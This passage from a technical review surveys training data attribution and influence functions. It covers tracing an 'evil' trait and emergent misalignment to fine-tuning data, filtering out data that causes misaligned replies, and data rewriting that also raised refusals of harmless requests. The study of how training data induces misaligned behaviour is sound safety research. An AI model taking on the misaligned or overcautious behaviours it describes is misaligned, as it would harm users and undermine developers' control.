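Their alternative replaces the query's loss with a measure of the trait. It uses a vector $v$ that represents the trait, such as "evil", as a direction in the model's internal activations at one layer. Let $f_v(q)$ be how strongly the query activates that direction. In this report's notation, the predicted change in activation when example $z$ is deleted is

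$$\frac{1}{N}\nabla f_v(q)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

This formula differs from the ordinary one only in the gradient on the left. Examples that promote the trait get negative scores, because deleting them should weaken it. For the revenge query, this measure pointed to text about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

Kowal and colleagues tested both kinds of score on four fine-tuning data sets, each half harmless and half bad. They deleted the examples that scored highest for the trait, retrained the model and had a language model rate how evil the retrained model's replies were. Deleting examples by either kind of score lowered the rating, and using the concept scores lowered it more on all four data sets.

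They also tested a much simpler method that needs no gradients and ranks training texts by how far their activations point along $v$. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, while the influence methods took about 1,160 seconds, not counting the time to approximate the inverse Hessian. The simple method worked well when the training data resembled the test questions. It sometimes failed completely on faulty solutions to mathematics problems, which are much less directly connected with evil. The gradient-based scores are therefore most useful when harmful data doesn't look like the behaviour it causes.

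### When deletion is the wrong change

Deleting a training example or giving it more weight only changes how strongly the model learns from it. A developer can also change the example itself so that the model learns something different. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared these options for abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer, in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*.

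They fine-tuned four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and used EK-FAC to score the fine-tuning examples against 300 unanswerable questions. They took the top and bottom 2.5 per cent of the ranked examples and retrained the models with those examples deleted, doubled in weight or rewritten, keeping the data in the same order each time.

Deleting or doubling the examples had weak, unstable effects, sometimes in the opposite direction to what the scores predicted. Trying other weights didn't help. Rewriting the responses as abstentions made all four models abstain more often, and rewriting them as confident answers made the models abstain less. Both rewrites had larger effects than rewriting random examples.

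One of the examples scored as harmful to abstention has a prompt asking whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know". The original response compares them anyway. Rewriting that response trains the model to admit ignorance instead of guessing.

The influence formula suggests why rewriting has more effect. Replacing example $z$ with a rewritten version $z'$ amounts to deleting one and adding the other, so the predicted change in a behaviour $B$ is

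$$\frac{1}{N}\nabla B^\top H^{-1}\big[\nabla L(z) - \nabla L(z')\big]$$

If the model already fits the original response well, the gradient for that response is small and deleting the example changes little. The gradient for the rewritten response may be large, because the model may assign it low probability. If the original scores 0.1 and the new version scores −2, deletion would change the behaviour by 0.1 and rewriting would change it by 2.1. When Luo and colleagues recalculated the scores with abstentions as the responses, the scores shifted strongly in the expected direction.

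In the experiment with safety refusals, the original 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.79 on one benchmark of harmful requests. Rewriting the highest-scoring examples as refusals raised this to 0.88, while rewriting random ones raised it only to 0.80. Deleting examples from either end of the ranking gave a score of 0.78. But the rewritten data also made the model refuse harmless requests, and its score on a test for this fell from 0.52 to 0.25.

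These results support using the scores to decide which examples to edit. They don't show that the original versions caused the behaviour, since the rewritten responses add new information. Deleting the examples tests that causal claim directly, and here it gave the claim little support.

### Finding wrong labels

Someone cleaning a data set needs only a good ranking, since a person will check the labels near the top.

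*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* tested this on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, after changing a fifth of the labels. It scored the images by how much they harmed a ResNet-18's predictions on 5,000 other images with verified labels, instead of scoring each image against itself. The table shows what share of the top tenth of each ranking had wrong labels. In a random ranking, the share would be about 20 per cent.

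| Method | Loss on verified images | Raw output for the correct class | Lead over the strongest rival class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 51% | 39% | 51% |
| TracIn | 54% | 83% | 70% |
| Influence functions with LiSSA | 65% | 49% | 78% |

Influence functions did best of the three when they measured the loss, but TracIn with its best measure did better than influence functions with theirs. No measure was best for every method. A user can choose between them without retraining by checking a small sample from the top of each list.

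The influence-function ranking was more reliable at the very top. At least 96 per cent of the labels in its first 1 per cent were wrong, whichever measure the paper used. Deleting the top tenth of the best influence-function ranking and retraining raised test accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. Doing the same with the best TracIn ranking raised it by 3.2 points, and deleting random images lowered it.

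Comparing the images' internal representations found wrong labels about as well as guessing, so the influence scores clearly use information that similarity alone misses. The experiment didn't compare the scores with ranking the images by their own loss, which would be a more demanding test and takes hardly any computation. Influence functions are therefore a proven way to find wrong labels, but these tests don't show whether the scores are worth the extra computation.

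### Correcting a mistake with a few training steps

A developer who wants to fix one wrong prediction can briefly continue training the existing model. The developer then needs to know how a few more steps on certain examples would change that prediction, which is close to the local change that influence scores describe.

Schioppa and colleagues tried this with BERT on sentence sentiment and a ResNet on CIFAR-10. For each mistake, they tested two ways of choosing 50 training examples for up to 50 further steps:

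- They took the examples that most supported the wrong prediction and changed their labels to the answer the model should have given.
- They took the examples that most opposed the wrong prediction and trained on them with their labels unchanged.

The baseline also changed labels, but on random training examples that had the same label as the wrong prediction. For BERT, both methods corrected far more mistakes than this baseline. For the ResNet, changing the labels of supporting examples raised the success rate by only about 2 per cent and reduced the number of steps by about 6 per cent. Training on opposing examples didn't work, partly because an example that counts against the wrong label isn't always evidence for the right one, and only 54 per cent of the opposing examples had the right label.

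Most labels in these data sets are correct, so changing 50 of them to fix one prediction gives the model false labels to learn from. Schioppa and colleagues therefore also checked how many predictions on other inputs stayed the same. Random examples are also an easy baseline to beat. A developer who knows the right answer could simply train the model on the misclassified input with that answer, so the scores are worth calculating only if they work better than this.

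### Choosing data for a new model

A developer choosing training data wants to know how well a model that hasn't been trained yet will do, on average over training runs, with one large selection of data instead of another. Scores for single examples from a past model don't directly answer this, and adding them up is unreliable because examples can be redundant. For example, Heo and colleagues found that selecting the instructions with the best individual scores worked worse than selecting instructions at random.

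Kowal and colleagues tested selection on OpenAssistant, a collection of real conversations, some of them toxic. Training Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. They then ranked the conversations by their expected contribution to the evil rating and trained only on the safest ones. The simple method that only compares activations with the trait vector did best. Trained on the 5 per cent of the data that this method ranked safest, the model again scored 67 for following instructions, with an evil rating of 0.8. Influence functions gave no advantage that would justify their extra computation, though the evil ratings were so low throughout that there was little harm to remove.

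Developers may also want to choose data before they have trained any model. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* found that scores from untrained networks still carried some information. Using such scores could save a lot of computation. But an untrained network hasn't learned anything, so good results from a selection method are weak evidence that its scores describe what a trained model learned.

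Outside language models, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) uses influence functions to trace a robot's successes and failures back to the human demonstrations it learned from, and then to choose better demonstrations. It measures influence on whether the robot completes its task. This suits the purpose better than measuring influence on imitation loss, because a small imitation error can make a robot drop a cup and a large one can be harmless.

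### Removing the data behind unwanted behaviour

A developer who finds that fine-tuning made a model malicious wants to know which group of examples to remove so that a retrained model behaves well. The developer can test an answer by removing those examples and retraining.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026). All the examples were bad, so the scores had to identify which did the most damage. They defined the behaviour using the fine-tuned model's own replies to test questions, weighted by a language model's ratings of their alignment. The weighting contrasts misaligned replies with acceptable ones, so that examples don't score highly just for teaching the model to give advice. Each time they removed examples, they retrained the model 12 times with different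 random seeds.

| Examples removed | Misaligned replies after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |

The scores were informative throughout the ranking. When Paulo and colleagues split the data into tenths by influence score and trained on one tenth at a time, the most influential tenth produced about 20 percentage points more misalignment than random examples did, and the least influential tenth about 20 points less. They also tested WildGuard, a classifier that rates how harmful a text is. Removing the 20 per cent of examples it rated most harmful made no significant difference.

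However, a fall from 45 to 40 per cent does little to make the model safe. A random 5 per cent of the data produced as much misalignment as all of it, so a filter has to catch almost everything. WildGuard could separate good advice from bad almost perfectly in a mixture of the two, and filtering with it changed the misalignment rate about as much as filtering with EK-FAC did.

*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (Rosser and Lee, July 2026) reported a similar test with less favourable results for influence functions. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, removed half of the mixture by different methods and retrained.

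| Method of choosing what to remove | Bad examples removed | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Comparing changes in activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe (a simple classifier on activations) | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model that reads each example | 5,837 | 0.0% |

Each rate comes from about 800 replies, so the difference between EK-FAC and random removal could easily be due to chance. EK-FAC did find more of the bad examples than random selection, but it left 1,751 of them in the data, more than enough to produce the behaviour if a few hundred can. Asking a language model to read the advice is a better way to find examples that are visibly bad.

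Rosser and Lee also tried to remove seven ordinary habits that the same kind of model shows after fine-tuning on 25,000 documents. Whichever method they used, removing the top-ranked 10 or 25 per cent of the documents mostly worked no better than removing random ones. They could reliably filter out only the refusal of harmful requests. Phrases like "your feelings are valid" appeared in about 0.2 per cent of the documents, but the model used them just as often after they removed the top-ranked 10 per cent.

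The failure may have more to do with the change to the data than with the scores. Most of the habits also appeared when Rosser and Lee trained only on programming problems, which suggests that the model had learned them earlier and that fine-tuning only brought them out. Removing fine-tuning documents can't undo what the model learned before fine-tuning. Filtering worked somewhat better when Rosser and Lee started from a version of the model that hadn't gone through the intermediate training stage.

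Rosser and Lee removed all bold formatting from the training documents and found that the model used bold as often as before. A commenter on their post disputed this result, reporting a quick replication in which removing bold from the right documents did make the model use it less.

Filtering can also work on data that developers use in practice. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *In-the-Wild Model Organisms*, studied the preference training of OLMo 2, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. They found a harmful behaviour that this training had introduced, traced it to particular pairs and confirmed the cause by retraining on modified data. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports that removing the pairs its probes flagged significantly reduced the behaviour. Both methods compare activations and don't use influence functions.

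### Explaining one model's output

A doctor who asks why a diagnostic model misread an X-ray wants to know about that particular model. Ordinary influence scores estimate only a local change to it, roughly the PBRF. Differentiating exactly through its training run comes much closer to the effect of repeating that run without the suspected example, but this requires a record of the run and smooth training.

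The user also has to say what needs explaining. "Why did the model say pneumonia?" and "Why did it say pneumonia and not bronchitis?" require different measurements. The first could use the probability of pneumonia, and the second could use how far that probability exceeds the probability of bronchitis. As in the FashionMNIST experiment, the two measurements could identify different training images as influential.

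Checking the explanation is harder still, because the LDS tests predictions about the average model. A method with a high LDS could be wrong about the particular model the doctor is using. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* also notes this limitation. For language models, the evidence from fact tracing supports treating high-scoring text as possible causes of the output. A developer can then remove a group of these texts and retrain, or at least fine-tune, to see whether the output changes.

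### Paying or blaming the people who supplied the data

Dividing payment among data suppliers requires scores with the right relative sizes as well as the right order. Suppose three suppliers' data has true effects of 8, 1.5 and 0.5 on a model's outputs. If payment is proportional to effect, their fair shares are 80, 15 and 5 per cent. Scores of 4, 3.5 and 2.5 would put the suppliers in the right order but give them 40, 35 and 25 per cent. The sizes of influence scores are often wrong even when the ranking is good, and most tests don't check the sizes.

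Some faster methods deliberately discard the sizes of the scores. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) describes a method that learns to reproduce a slower method's ranking. The paper names compensation for creators as a possible use, but acknowledges that the method may lose information about how strong the influence is and how concentrated it is. The faster method also inherits any mistakes the slower one makes.

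Duplicate data makes it harder to decide what to pay each supplier. In the earlier example of a spam filter trained on two identical emails, the word's coefficient is 0.952 with both emails, 0.909 with one and 0 with neither. If two suppliers contributed one email each and were paid according to the effect of deleting it, each would earn 0.043, although the two emails together produced the whole 0.952. Shapley values, a method from game theory, avoid this by averaging what each supplier adds over every order in which the data could arrive. An email adds 0.909 if it comes first and 0.043 if it comes second, so each supplier earns 0.476.

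But under Shapley values, a supplier can earn more by submitting duplicates. If one supplier submits a second copy, the coefficient rises only to 0.968, and each of the three emails earns 0.323. The supplier with two copies gets 0.645, and the other's payment falls from 0.476 to 0.323. Calculating Shapley values also means estimating the effects of many subsets, which normally requires a lot of retraining.

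Suppliers without access to a developer's model could train a substitute and calculate the scores on that. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* found that this works fairly well if the substitute has the same type of architecture, even if its size differs. It failed when the type of architecture was different, even when the substitute learned from the original model's outputs. The experiments also assumed access to the full training data, which a single photographer wouldn't have.

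Assigning blame requires a different comparison from deciding payment. A photographer's case against an image generator depends on what the generator would produce if no copy of the work had been in its training data, and a local score for one copy doesn't measure this. Showing that the work was in the training data is a separate task. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that inference attacks, which try to establish from the outside whether a work was used, leave it to creators to discover the violation, prove it and take legal action.

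The same paper describes a way to give credit without measuring influence. If a data set is free to use as long as the developer names its creators, the developer can name them whether or not their data affected any particular output. For payments that depend on influence, the paper says researchers still need to work out how training goals and interactions between data should affect the data's value.

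### The uses compared

| Use | Question the user needs answered | What influence scores supply | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding wrong labels | Which labels should a person check first? | A ranking of examples by estimated harm | Good on artificial errors, but without a comparison with ranking by loss |
| Correcting a mistake | How would a few more training steps change this prediction? | The estimated effect of a small local change | Good for BERT, slight for a ResNet, and only against random examples |
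| Choosing where to edit data | Which examples would change the model most if rewritten? | Examples related to the behaviour, scored for their original content | Fairly good for abstention and refusal, with more refusals of harmless requests |
| Choosing data for a new model | How would a new model do on average with this selection? | Scores for single examples, usually from a past model | Mixed, with simpler methods sometimes better |
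| Removing the cause of unwanted behaviour | Would a model retrained without this group still behave badly? | A ranking of examples, whose effects may not add up | Informative rankings, but often weaker filtering than a probe or a language model |
| Explaining one model's output | What would this training run have produced without the example? | A local change to the finished model | Weak for ordinary scores, strong for exact differentiation in the few settings tested |
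| Paying suppliers | How much did each supplier's data contribute, including shared contributions? | Estimates for single examples, often of the wrong size | Weak |
| Blaming a developer for using someone's work | What would the model produce if it had never seen any copy? | A local change for each copy, often near zero for memorised work | Very weak |
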